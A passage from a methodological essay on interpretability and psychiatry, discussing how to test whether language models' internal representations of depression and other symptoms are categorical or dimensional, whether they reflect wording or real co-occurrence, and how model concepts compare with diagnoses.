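None of these tests asks the question that taxometric analysis asks, which is whether a varied sample of cases falls into two groups on several measurements at once. Searches in December 2026 found no taxometric study of a neural network's activations. The psychiatric procedure could be adapted roughly as follows, with depression in diary entries as the example:

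1. Draw several thousand entries at random from one source, regardless of how depressed they sound. Each entry is a case.
2. Cut each entry into four parts and run each part through the model separately. Measure how far its activation lies along a direction for depression. The four measurements are the indicators.
3. Check that the indicators separate the provisional groups well and are nearly uncorrelated within them.
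4. Run MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode on the real measurements and on simulated dimensional and categorical data, and calculate the CCFI.
5. Run the same procedure on a property that is certainly categorical, such as whether an entry is in English or French, and on one that is certainly continuous, such as the temperature an entry mentions. If it gets these wrong, its result for depression means little.
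6. Repeat the analysis on an untrained model. If the same two groups appear, the model didn't need to learn anything to separate them.

Ruscio and Wang recommend that psychologists also repeat a study in different populations and with different measures. For a language model, a second set of indicators might include a probe's output, the model's rating of the writer's mood, and the probability it gives to gloomy continuations. Repeating a study is much easier than in psychiatry, because a researcher can process a million diary entries without recruiting anyone. The researcher can also rewrite an entry to make it slightly more hopeless and measure it again, which nobody can do with a patient.

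But activations violate several of the method's requirements. For example, if we measure depression at four layers and treat the measurements as four indicators, they will probably be correlated within each group, which violates local independence. Each layer of a typical language model adds to the running total from earlier layers, so much of the activation at layer 15 is still present at layer 16. If a mention of a funeral raises the measurement at one layer for reasons unrelated to depression, it will probably raise the measurement at the next layer too.

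Running the model twice doesn't help either, because the same text normally produces the same activations. Splitting each entry into parts is better, because the funeral may come up in only one part, but the parts still share a writer and often a subject.

SAE features create a different problem, because most of them are zero on most inputs. In the JumpReLU design, a feature with a threshold of 3 turns a value of 2.9 into 0 but leaves 3.1 unchanged, so the SAE itself creates a gap in the data between 0 and 3. Other designs also produce many zeros and a long tail, so the data are heavily skewed and most cases tie at zero. A researcher can avoid much of this by measuring how far activations lie along the feature's direction, without applying the threshold.

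Concepts can also be rare. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists a feature that promotes words such as "taxonomic" and "taxon" and is active on 0.266% of tokens (words or pieces of words). A random sample of 300 tokens would contain fewer than one active token on average. Finding the recommended minimum of 50 active tokens would take a sample of about 19,000, and they would make up only about 0.27% of it, far below the recommended 10%.

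Adding texts that strongly activate the feature to the sample can create a pseudotaxon, just as merging clinic patients with the general population can. It is safer to sample at random from a narrower source in which the concept is common, such as a bereavement forum, though the result would then apply only to that forum.

### Why contrast pairs look like two groups

Interpretability researchers often choose extreme examples deliberately when they want to find the direction for a concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), for example, gives an AI agent instructions to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, one positive and one negative in each pair. The agent then takes the difference between the average activations. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same formula for what it calls binary concepts:

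direction = average activation of positive examples − average activation of negative examples

*Don't Ask* (2026) creates its opposite poles with two system prompts, which are standing instructions to the model. The researchers collect the model's answers to the same 20 to 24 neutral questions under each prompt and choose the layer where the two poles are furthest apart relative to the spread within each.

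These are sensible ways to find a direction, because extreme cases differ clearly. But if the same examples form two clumps when plotted along that direction, it would be a mistake to conclude that the concept is a category.

This example shows how strong the illusion can be. Severity is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so there are no groups. Each of three indicators equals severity plus its own independent noise, with a variance of 1. The researcher keeps only the top and bottom tenths of the population by severity.

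1. Severity averages about +1.755 in the top tenth and −1.755 in the bottom tenth. Its variance within each tenth is only about 0.17.
2. The noise is independent, so the covariance of two indicators equals the variance of severity. Among cases from one tail, it is therefore about 0.17.
3. In an even mix of the two tails, Meehl's formula adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 3.51² = 3.08, because the averages are 3.51 apart. The covariance is then about 3.25.

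In an actual MAXCOV analysis, the researcher would slice the sample by the third indicator. The middle slices would contain mostly the less extreme members of each tail, which lowers the peak somewhat. The covariances of the other two indicators would be:

| Score on the slicing indicator | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
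| Top and bottom tenths only | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 2.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The first row is flat, as expected for a dimension, but the second peaks as a clear taxon would. The two tails differ by more than three standard deviations on each indicator, and the correlation within each tail is only about .14. Both figures easily meet the recommended standards, so the usual checks on indicators would not catch the mistake of treating this dimension as a taxon.

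A classifier could also do well on the selected cases without there being a gap. If it labeled every case with a positive score on one indicator "high" and every other case "low", it would label about 95% of the selected cases correctly. In the whole population, it would correctly identify whether severity was above or below average only 75% of the time. High accuracy on contrast pairs is therefore no evidence of a gap.

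Researchers can still use contrast pairs to find a direction for a taxometric study, as long as they test it on a fresh, unselected sample. Choosing the layer where the poles are furthest apart is more doubtful, because the layer with the clearest division may not be the one that most affects the model's answers. In one of Cacioli's models, the jump at 10 was clear in the middle layers, but altering the direction for that boundary changed the model's confidence about 35 times as much at layer 5 as at layer 16.

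### What a positive result would show

If a study of randomly chosen diary entries gave a CCFI of .80 and passed all its checks, it would show that these entries fall into two groups on these measurements of this model, but not whether people fall into two groups.

Ruscio and Wang explain that a category among people requires something like a single decisive cause, a threshold that some people cross, or an interaction between causes. In a model, the decisive cause could be a word. Perhaps writers with a diagnosis mention "depression" and other writers don't, however low they feel. The researcher could replace that word and related ones with neutral terms and repeat the analysis. If the groups merge, the category came from vocabulary. If they stay separate, the researcher could compare them with questionnaire scores from the same writers. If those scores run smoothly from one group to the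 other, the division probably comes from how people write or from the model. If the scores have a gap in the same place, the case for two kinds of people is much stronger, but most of the evidence comes from the questionnaire.

A positive result would not show that the model treats the concept as a category. In the animal-drawing network, requests for giraffes would probably form a taxon because they all produce similar settings of the fifty numbers, yet the later layers would use only graded attributes. Conversely, a model might represent the severity of depression in diary entries as a continuum but recommend a crisis line only above a certain level. A taxometric study of its activations would find a dimension, so to find the cut-off, a researcher would have to raise the severity step by step and see when the model's advice changed.

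## Do language models capture how symptoms occur together, or how people write about them?

Language models can predict, to some extent, which symptoms people will report together. Joseph Kambeitz and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Mental Health*. According to the University of Cologne's *Artificial intelligence can improve psychiatric diagnosis*, they used GPT-3, Llama and BERT to analyse four clinical questionnaires, and had more than 50,000 completed forms on depression, anxiety, psychosis risk and autism. The models turned each questionnaire item into an embedding, and items with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For each pair of items, the researchers compared the similarity of the embeddings with the correlation between people's answers.

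In the first version of the study, the significant correlations between these two measures ranged from 0.18 to 0.57, so the embeddings accounted for 3% to 32% of the variation in how strongly answers went together. Predictors that the researchers trained on the embeddings did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.81. But because these predictors also learn from real answers, their success shows only that embeddings contain useful information, not that the models had already arranged symptoms as patients experience them.

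According to the university's account, the models "recognize" associations between symptoms that often occur together, such as lack of drive and loss of pleasure. But the terms for these two symptoms also have similar meanings, so a model could place them close together without having learned anything about who has the symptoms.

The wording of survey items can predict how answers correlate, even in surveys that have nothing to do with illness. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) review this research in *semanticfa*. In workplace surveys, the similarity of items, as measured by early methods, explained 47% to 79% of the variation in the correlations between answers. The same methods predicted almost nothing for a personality questionnaire, but a newer model's predictions correlated at 0.59 with the observed correlations between new items. How well wording predicts these correlations depends on both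 the questionnaire and the model.

Someone who agrees with "I feel down" will probably agree with "I feel low", because the two items ask nearly the same question. As *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) points out, similar items may draw similar answers even if the conditions they measure do not overlap. Similar wording could therefore raise both the correlation between people's answers and the similarity between embeddings. The model would then match the questionnaire data only because the items are worded alike.

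Both explanations can be true. Embedding models learn partly from which words appear in similar contexts. If tired people often write about sleeping badly, a model may place fatigue near insomnia because people who have both symptoms write about both.

### How wording alone can produce a symptom structure

Lin (2026), in *COMPASS 2.0*, tried to separate these explanations using clinical interviews. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers use representational similarity analysis to compare systems that have no measurements in common, such as a brain and a computer model. They make a table for each system of how different every pair of items is, then correlate the two tables. With r as the correlation between items j and k, the entry for that pair is

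dissimilarity(j, k) = 1 − r(j, k)

Suppose that fatigue and insomnia correlate at 0.7 in people's answers, and fatigue and guilt at 0.3. Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives table entries of 0.3 and 0.7. If a model's table also has a low value for fatigue and insomnia and a high one for fatigue and guilt, the two structures agree on this point, whatever units each table started from.

Lin built a table of each person's score on every questionnaire item by comparing the embedding of each thing the person said with the embedding of the item. These scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to the speaker.

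For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and three items have the embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). We score a remark on an item by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so a remark with the embedding (2, 1) scores 2, 2.2 and 1. If people's remarks are random, with the two numbers in their embeddings varying independently and with equal variance, scores will still correlate at 0.8 for the first two items, 0.6 for the last two, and 0 for the first and third, which are exactly the similarities between the items' embeddings.

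In general, if the columns of a matrix A are the item embeddings and Σ is the covariance of the speech embeddings, the covariance of the scores is

C = AᵀΣA

When speech varies equally in every direction, C is proportional to AᵀA, the table of similarities between items. Lin calls this the wording null. For example, two questionnaire items about sleep, one from a depression scale and one from a post-traumatic stress scale, have embeddings with a similarity of 0.90. So any remark about sleep raises both scores, whether or not the two kinds of sleep problem occur in the same people.

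Lin used interviews with 189 people for a first analysis and with 86 others to confirm it. All of them had completed 25 items about depression and post-traumatic stress, which gives 300 pairs. The results for one small embedding model were:

| Tables compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and item wording | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Speech and people's answers | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| People's answers and item wording | 0.59 | 0.43 |
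| Speech and people's answers, after adjusting for wording | 0.03 | 0.13 |

People's own answers also followed the wording, and nearly all of the agreement in the first group disappeared after the adjustment. Without these results, the second row would have looked like moderate success. The structure of the speech scores was also almost identical in the two groups, with a correlation of 0.92. A high replication rate is not reassuring here, because Lin used the same 25 items both times.

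The main planned test, which more thoroughly removed the structure expected from wording, found no significant agreement with people's answers. It could easily have missed moderate structure, which it detected only 15% of the time in simulations with 189 people, compared with 94% for strong structure. Half of the answers in the first group were no longer than 12 words, and the language models were small enough to run locally. Larger models may well understand a conversation better, though Lin argues that researchers who prompt them with questionnaire items still need the same check.

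Lin then paired each interview with someone else's questionnaire. The agreement between the two structures did not change (it was still 0.33 for one scoring method), because the correlations among questionnaire answers do not depend on which interview each questionnaire is paired with. But the correlation between depression scores from speech and questionnaire totals fell from 0.54 with the correct pairing to between −0.15 and 0.14 after shuffling.

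Speech therefore carried information mostly about the speaker's general distress, and much less about which symptoms the person had. This comparison scored speech using a model that classifies whether a remark supports or contradicts a statement, a distinction that embeddings handle badly. In one example, a remark had an embedding similarity of 0.68 to a statement about a therapist and 0.71 to the reversed statement.

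### What people write without a questionnaire

Researchers can avoid questionnaire wording by studying what people write unprompted. *Uncovering psychopathology structure in the naturalistic language of online mental health communities* covers 87,007 descriptions by more than 55,000 users of 27 Reddit forums, each devoted to a diagnosis or trait. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the forums were, then ran a factor analysis on the similarities.

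At the lowest level, the factors resembled the broad spectra of HiTOP, the dimensional alternative to the DSM, and included internalizing, detachment, thought disorder, substance use and antagonism. The higher levels did not match HiTOP. Instead of a general factor of mental disorder, the analysis found a factor that reflected whether writers attributed their problems to themselves or to something outside them.

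The study presents the lower-level match as evidence that HiTOP is valid. The match weakens the objection that HiTOP merely reflects the questionnaires it was based on. But Reddit users had already sorted the posts by diagnosis, and many people in a forum about a disorder have read descriptions of it. The analysis also measured whether forums use similar language, not whether the same people have both conditions. If people with social anxiety and people with depression both write about staying at home, their forums will look similar even if nobody has both conditions.

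In a network analysis of Reddit's mental health communities, Evkoski and colleagues (2026) found associations between disorders that often diverged from formal diagnostic criteria.

In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) tried to control for how people write. They averaged the embeddings of posts in each of 28 Reddit forums, 17 about mental health and 11 about subjects such as fitness or legal advice. They compared the distances between forums with an "expert matrix" that lists which of 14 symptoms belong to each forum. Among the 17 mental health forums, the correlation was 0.54 for a smaller embedding model and 0.63 for a larger one. Training the models to recognise which forum a post came from raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.76.

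The controls reduced the agreement but did not eliminate it. For the smaller model before this extra training, the correlation started at 0.70 and changed as follows:

| Feature of the posts controlled for | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 0.68 |
| Writing style | 0.64 |
| Words about feelings and social life | 0.57 |
| Topics | 0.42 |

The starting value of 0.70 matches the result for all 28 forums, not the 0.54 for the mental health forums alone. The expert matrix assigns no symptoms to the other forums, so a model can score well just by separating mental health forums from those on topics such as fitness and legal advice. Simply dividing the forums into these two groups gives a correlation of 0.71 with the matrix. Some of the remaining 0.42 may come from that division, so the controls provide weaker evidence than they seem to about how the models relate one disorder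 to another.

The expert matrix is also a questionable standard. It has no entry for hallucinations, delusions or mania. As a result, schizophrenia and depression share seven of the nine symptoms listed for either, while anxiety and depression share only four of ten. This places depression much closer to schizophrenia than to anxiety, which most psychiatrists would not expect. The two people who filled in the matrix agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but this only shows that they applied the same rules. A model could differ from the matrix because the model represents the disorders better.

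### Symptoms inside a model

In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of depression symptoms in the activations of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. Psychiatrists first sorted 51 excerpts from six clinical sources, including the DSM, into mood, physical symptoms and suicidality.

In a pilot, excerpts from one source stood apart from all the others, regardless of what they described, because that source listed symptoms as bullet points. The researchers therefore had another language model rewrite every excerpt as ordinary third-person prose, and checked the results. If they had overlooked the formatting, they might have mistaken its effect for a difference between kinds of depression.

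They then measured how far apart the three groups were at each layer. Three of their eight distance measures gave the clearest separation at layer 21, so they averaged each group's activations there to obtain a "symptom vector". To test the vectors, they used 423 new passages from a memoir of depression, a clinical handbook and Reddit. They adjusted the scores for overlap, because the three vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. The median scores were:

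| Subject of the passages | Mood score | Physical score | Suicidality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Physical symptoms | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the passages about that symptom score highest, and Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the vectors agree with clinicians' labels. But in each row, the highest score is for suicidality. A clinic could use these vectors to compare two passages on one symptom. If it took the highest score as a passage's main symptom, however, it would usually label passages about poor sleep or low mood as suicidal.

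The sources may also have contributed to the differences. All the mood passages came from the two books, while 106 of the 141 passages about suicidality came from Reddit. Rewriting the passages in the third person removes some differences in style, but probably not all differences in what book authors and Reddit users mention.

The researchers also built a single depression vector by subtracting the average activation of nine cheerful excerpts from the average of the symptom vectors. It distinguished the 423 depressive passages from 423 descriptions of happy moments with an AUC of 0.789, meaning a randomly chosen depressive passage scores higher than a randomly chosen happy one about 79% of the time.

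This comparison cannot show whether the vector responds to depression specifically or to unpleasantness in general. The happy moment with the highest depression score was about a sore throat that had cleared up, so the vector may partly respond to any mention of illness. Passages about grief, anger and physical disease would make a harder test.

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) went further and asked whether symptoms inside a model cause one another, as they do in people according to the network theory. They trained a version of a sparse autoencoder on labelled synthetic text to have one feature for each of twelve symptoms. The symptoms formed six opposing pairs from depression and mania, such as low self-esteem and grandiosity.

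The researchers then had twelve open models answer 30 questions about the symptoms over 50 rounds. When answering a question, a model saw only its previous answers to the other 29. For the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially strengthened one feature, such as guilt. Other depression features became active too, and many stayed active after the strengthening ended. Mania features reinforced one another in the same way, while effects between the two groups were weaker. These results come mainly from one of the larger models.

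A simpler explanation is that a model tends to produce consistent text, so after 29 gloomy answers, a gloomy thirtieth is likely. Lee and colleagues reply that instructions to respond normally were less effective when several features were active than when only one was, whereas a tendency toward consistency would predict the reverse. That prediction is doubtful, because several gloomy statements that support one another seem at least as consistent as one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cleanly rule out every alternative.

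Their choice of symptoms also makes meaning and co-occurrence hard to separate. Grandiosity and low self-esteem are opposites in meaning, so a model that followed meaning alone should keep them apart. In bipolar disorder, the same person has both depression and mania, sometimes in the same episode. The model's pattern could still resemble how a person feels on a given day, but only data collected from people over time could show whether it does.

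### Where models and patients differ

Disagreements between models and patients are often more informative than agreements, because shared wording explains them less easily. In *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 essays in which 955 people described whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks. GPT-4 estimated each person's score on the nine symptoms of a standard questionnaire, which the participants had also completed.

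Two psychology experts rated 209 of the essays. For these essays, GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.70 with people's own answers and at about 0.81 with the experts' ratings, close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.83). GPT-5 agreed somewhat less than GPT-4 with people's own answers.

The essays explicitly mentioned only about a quarter of the symptoms, so GPT-4 had to infer the rest. For example, when an essay did not mention low mood, GPT-4 estimated it largely from loss of interest. The correlations among GPT-4's scores therefore partly reflect its assumptions about which symptoms go together.

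These correlations resembled the ones in people's answers, except that GPT-4 linked suicidal thoughts too weakly to the other symptoms and restlessness or slowed movement too strongly. The experts had read the same essays as GPT-4, and its scores for suicidal thoughts agreed much better with theirs than with people's own answers. This is probably because people often left suicidal thoughts out of their essays but reported them when asked in a questionnaire. If so, part of the problem is missing information in the essays, which a more capable model would not necessarily solve.

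Wording may explain other mismatches. *Do societal concepts and experiences of psychopathology align?* reports a comparison using a new questionnaire that neither the participants nor the models had seen. It covered 71 dimensions of mental disorder, and 780 people completed it. The researchers grouped the items by people's answers, by embeddings from two models, and by asking ChatGPT to sort them. The models' groupings matched 77% of the factors in people's answers.

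In 16 cases they did not match, and the researchers suggest the models had grouped symptoms or behaviours by superficial similarity instead of psychological mechanism. The researchers treat the models as a record of what society believes, so they attribute the mistakes to common misunderstandings of mental illness. But an embedding model could also group two items because they are worded similarly, even if hardly anyone believes the problems are related. Models cannot have memorised the structure of a new questionnaire, but similar wording can still affect people's answers to it.

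*Language or Syndrome?* examines whether the general factor of mental disorder comes from language. In a sample of 985 people, embeddings and self-reports produced similar clusters and a similar general factor. But the self-reports were more strongly associated with people's mental health histories, so the answers contained clinically relevant information that the wording lacked.

Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues, possibly from the same project, that compared embeddings of 145 Japanese items about psychiatric symptoms with people's answers to them. The general factors from the two sources had a congruence of 0.97, where 1 means the same pattern of loadings. The narrower factors differed more. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings, plausibly because they share causes in the body even though people describe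 them in different words.

A congruence of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. For loadings a on one factor and b on the other, the formula is

congruence = Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

Suppose three items load 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on the first factor, and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on the second. The order is reversed, yet the congruence is 1.06 ÷ 1.10 = 0.96. Any two general factors with fairly even, positive loadings will have high congruence. Even embeddings of unrelated sentences usually have a similarity well above zero, so we should expect a general factor from almost any list of sentences. The disagreement about insomnia is better evidence of what embeddings miss.

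### Testing pairs that sound alike but do not occur together

Most symptom pairs cannot separate the two explanations, because symptoms that sound alike often do occur together. Researchers would need pairs for which the explanations make opposite predictions. Possible examples are:

| | Often occur in the same people | Rarely occur in the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Sound alike | Feeling sad and feeling hopeless | Sleeping far too little and sleeping far too much |
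| Sound different | Lying awake and having physical aches | Fear of spiders and spending sprees |

If a model's distances between symptoms reflect wording, the two sleep problems should be closer together than lying awake and physical aches. The reverse should be true if the distances reflect how often symptoms occur together. Either way, sadness should be close to hopelessness, and fear of spiders should be far from spending sprees.

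A full test would use many such pairs and proceed roughly as follows:

1. People rate how alike the two descriptions in each pair sound. An embedding model is a poor judge for this purpose, because its similarities may already reflect which symptoms people write about together.
2. Researchers measure how often the symptoms occur together, without relying on similar questions. For instance, they could measure sleep with a wrist sensor and have a clinician ask about aches.
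3. They record how close together the model places the two symptoms and fit the equation

closeness in the model = a + b × similarity of wording + c × co-occurrence

If c is near zero and the estimate is precise, the model's arrangement of symptoms follows wording. If b is near zero and c is large, it follows co-occurrence. Both would probably be substantial if people tend to describe related symptoms in related words.

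A separate experiment could measure how much wording affects people's answers. Researchers would write several versions of each item and assign them to participants at random. If answers to two items correlate at 0.60 when the items use similar words, and at 0.45 when they use different words with the same meanings, then about 0.15 of the 0.60 would come from wording, and the rest would need another explanation.

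The distance between two symptoms' embeddings is also only one measure of what a model has learned. Sleeping too little and sleeping too much are both about sleep, so similar embeddings may be useful even if the model has learned that few people have both at once. Researchers should therefore also describe a person with one symptom and have the model estimate how likely the other is. If the estimates track how often symptoms occur together but the distances track wording, the model has learned which symptoms co-occur even though the distances don't show it.

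A model could predict which symptoms occur together just because it learned from textbooks that mention both. To check this, researchers could choose pairs of symptoms that people seldom discuss together and measure how often those symptoms occur together in data collected after the model's training ended.

Lin proposes a related experiment for models that assess individual people. Researchers would first reword the questionnaire items while keeping a person's speech the same, then keep the items the same and change the speaker. If the scores change a lot with the wording but little with the speaker, they mainly reflect the questionnaire.

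## How could we tell whether a model's concept matches, cuts across or improves on a human one?

Suppose a language model groups patients in a way that the wording of their questionnaires does not explain. To find out whether its grouping matches, cuts across or improves on a diagnosis, a researcher needs definitions of those three terms that are exact enough to check against patients' records.

### One clinic, two groupings

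A diagnosis covers 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients, and a feature in a model is active on the records of 200 patients at the same clinic. The more patients the two groups share, the more closely they match.

Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 200 have a diagnosis and 200 are in the model's group. If 180 patients are in both, the two concepts nearly match. The groupings disagree about 40 patients, 20 who have only the diagnosis and 20 who are only in the model's group. Kappa, the chance-corrected measure used for agreement between clinicians, would be 0.875.

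If only 40 patients belong to both, the model's concept cuts across the diagnosis. A fifth of the clinic's patients have the diagnosis, and so do a fifth of the model's group, as we would expect if that group had been picked at random. Kappa is zero, and knowing a patient's diagnosis doesn't help predict whether the feature is active. If the groups had no patients in common, knowing the diagnosis would help, because it would rule the feature out.

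Improvement can't be read off the overlap, because it also depends on an outcome. Suppose that 220 of the patients relapse within a year:

| | Relapse inside the group | Relapse outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 60 of 200 (30%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Model's concept | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |

The share of the variation in relapse that a grouping accounts for is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two relapse rates)² ÷ r(1 − r)

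where p is the proportion of patients in the group and r is the overall relapse rate, here 0.22. This gives about 1% for the diagnosis and 21% for the model's concept, which is clearly the better predictor of relapse.

A near match could not have produced these figures. With an overlap of 180, the model's group would include only 20 patients without the diagnosis. Even if all 20 relapsed and the group also included all 60 diagnosed patients who relapsed, its relapse rate would be only 40%. A concept that predicts much better than a diagnosis must classify many people differently.

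The better predictor doesn't necessarily make the other one redundant. With an overlap of 40, the relapses might be distributed like this:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 160 (19%) |
| No diagnosis | 90 of 160 (56%) | 70 of 640 (11%) |

In both columns, patients with the diagnosis relapse more often. A doctor who wanted to predict relapse would do best to use both groupings.

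### Concepts as sets

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, compare concepts in much the same way. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs that people apply it to, and a feature's concept as the set of inputs on which the feature is active. A feature can then fit a human concept in three increasingly strict ways:

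- **Detection:** the feature is active on every member of the human set, and perhaps on other inputs too.
- **Separation:** it is active on every member and on nothing else in the data.
- **Approximation:** its boundary also fits closely on possible inputs that the data do not include.

The difference between separation and approximation matters in practice. If everyone with the diagnosis at one clinic takes the same drug, and no one else there does, a feature for the drug's name will separate the diagnosed patients perfectly. It will fail to do so at a clinic that prescribes a different drug.

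Zhang and colleagues also allow a concept to be represented by several features that are all active at once. In one artificial data set, where a concept was surrounded by others, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.405, where 1 is a perfect match. Seven features together reached 0.887. So a researcher who finds no single feature for depression can't conclude that the model has no concept of depression.

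They then tested 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using the first letters of words. People agree on which words begin with "b", so a mismatch can't be blamed on vague human categories. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "a b near the start".

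Even that description was imperfect. A rule the researchers fitted to the feature looked nearly right on held-out tokens, where it scored 0.93, but it scored only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

The features also failed to preserve relations between human concepts. Every word beginning with "tw" begins with "t", but of 58,104 such nested pairs, only 0.8% were strictly nested in the SAEs. Some overlaps between features suggested a new category. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting were both active on "add", "insert" and "delete", all ways of editing a list. The researchers could find no meaning in other overlaps, although the features were active together 18 times as often as expected.

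Treating a concept as a set of examples has limits. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) points out that nobody could learn the natural numbers from a complete set of examples, because there are infinitely many, and that people learn some concepts through others. The human set may also be wrong. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares SAE features with concepts that people have labelled, but treats the labels as only one possible reference, because they depend on the vocabulary and the annotators. Overlap therefore measures agreement, and a low overlap doesn't show whether the model's concept or the human one is wrong.

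### Prediction can improve without a new kind

The model's concept in our clinic predicts relapse better than the diagnosis does, but that doesn't make it more real. The feature may be active on any record that mentions living alone, a missed appointment or an earlier admission. Each of these could raise the risk of relapse for a different reason, so the 200 patients might have no cause in common.

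Psychiatry has good evidence on how much prediction can improve without anyone discovering a new disorder. *The Reliability and Validity of Discrete and Continuous Measures of Psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants in two meta-analyses. Using a continuous score instead of a category raised reliability by about 15% and validity by 37%, with little sign of exceptions for any type of disorder or sample. If a diagnosis correlates at 0.20 with some outcome, a 37% increase brings the correlation to about 0.27. A study would then need about 100 participants instead of 190 for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation.

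Diagnostic categories are less reliable than total scores partly because a small change can move someone across a threshold. *Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* describes a study in which parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms of depression from 0 to 3 on two occasions, one to two weeks apart. The totals agreed well, with a correlation of 0.83. But a child whose total drops by one point could lose the diagnosis if the cut-off lies between the two scores.

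A category also groups someone just above the threshold with the most severe cases. If scores follow a bell curve and the outcome changes steadily with them, dividing people into the top quarter and everyone else reduces the correlation with the outcome to 73% of its original value. Restoring the full scores raises the correlation by 36%, almost exactly the gain that Markon and colleagues report. Their result can therefore be explained by removing the threshold while keeping the same questions and trait, without any new concept of the disorder.

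The score's advantage over the diagnosis doesn't show that there are no categories, either. Even if depressed people formed a true taxon, someone with nine symptoms would be more likely to belong to it than someone with five, so the score would still carry more information than the diagnosis. The advantage disappears if relapse is equally rare at every score below 20 and equally common at every score from 20 up, because splitting patients at 20 then predicts relapse as well as the full score does.

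A model's features vary in strength, while a diagnosis is a yes or a no, so a feature may predict better than a diagnosis only because it is continuous. For a fair comparison, interpretability researchers should test the feature against a symptom score, which is also continuous.

### Five criteria and how each can mislead

A model's concept could improve on a human one by predicting new outcomes, transferring to new populations, showing who will respond to a treatment, giving a shorter description, or being something people can learn and use.

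The outcomes have to be new because an SAE has so many features to choose from. Imagine 16,000 features that have nothing to do with relapse, each active on 200 of our patients. The best of them would still show a difference in relapse of about 13 percentage points by luck, which is more than the diagnosis's 10. Testing that feature on other patients would show that the difference was luck. But new outcomes from the same source can be biased in the same way as the old ones. If one hospital telephones its patients every month, it will record more relapses than a hospital that waits for them to return. A feature that responds to the first hospital's style of note-taking will keep predicting recorded relapse, although it has nothing to do with the illness.

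Testing at different hospitals would probably expose that feature too, unless they all used the same template for their notes. A good concept can also fail to transfer. A feature for winter depression might predict relapse in Norway but be useless near the equator, where day length hardly changes.

Response to treatment is a stronger test of whether a concept tracks a real kind, if researchers assign the treatment at random. But some people break down certain drugs slowly, so an ordinary dose affects them like a larger one. A feature that picked out these people could predict who benefits from an antidepressant. That would be useful to a doctor, but the feature would track a biological difference in how the liver handles the drug, not a kind of depression.

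A grouping shortens a description when one fact replaces many, as a diagnosis of neurosyphilis replaces a long list of unexplained symptoms. But a shorter description doesn't always improve understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a compressed zip file does not obviously provide more understanding than the original. A short definition may also leave out structure that people rely on. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares human and machine categories using psychologists' ratings of typicality, which rate an orange as a very typical fruit but not a squash. A list of fruits without these ratings would be shorter, but it would lose that information.

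Teachability has perhaps the weakest connection to truth. People can learn the twelve star signs in an afternoon and apply them reliably, but the signs don't predict health. How easily people learn a concept also depends on what they already know. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a teacher passes on only a small seed, which grows into the full concept because teacher and pupil share a world. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn the concept from very little. Explaining "horse" to people who have no horses takes much longer, but that doesn't make "horse" a worse concept.

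If a concept met all five criteria, there would be a strong case that it improves on the human one. Most concepts will meet only some, and there is no neutral way to combine the results into an overall judgment.

### Better for what?

Suppose the clinic's doctors also want to predict who will respond to a drug. Half of the diagnosed patients respond, compared with 20% of the others, and the feature makes no difference once the diagnosis is known. With an overlap of 40, the response rate is then 26% both inside and outside the model's group. The doctors can therefore use the diagnosis, but not the model's concept, to help choose the drug.

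The clinic should give its 200 places in a relapse-prevention programme to the model's group, in which 120 people will relapse, compared with 60 in the diagnostic group. It should use the diagnosis to decide who gets the drug. Neither grouping is better in general, as we would expect of practical kinds.

How easily each concept can be applied also matters. A nurse may be able to apply a checklist in ten minutes, whereas the feature might need a full transcript, access to the model's activations, and a patient who agrees to both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly argue that how precise an explanation of a model needs to be depends on whether someone wants to steer the model roughly, guarantee its safety or satisfy their curiosity.

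Once the clinic has chosen a purpose, it can use its records to determine which grouping serves that purpose better. But the claim that the model's concept is better than the diagnosis is incomplete unless it specifies the outcome, the population and the cost.

### Signs of a missing concept

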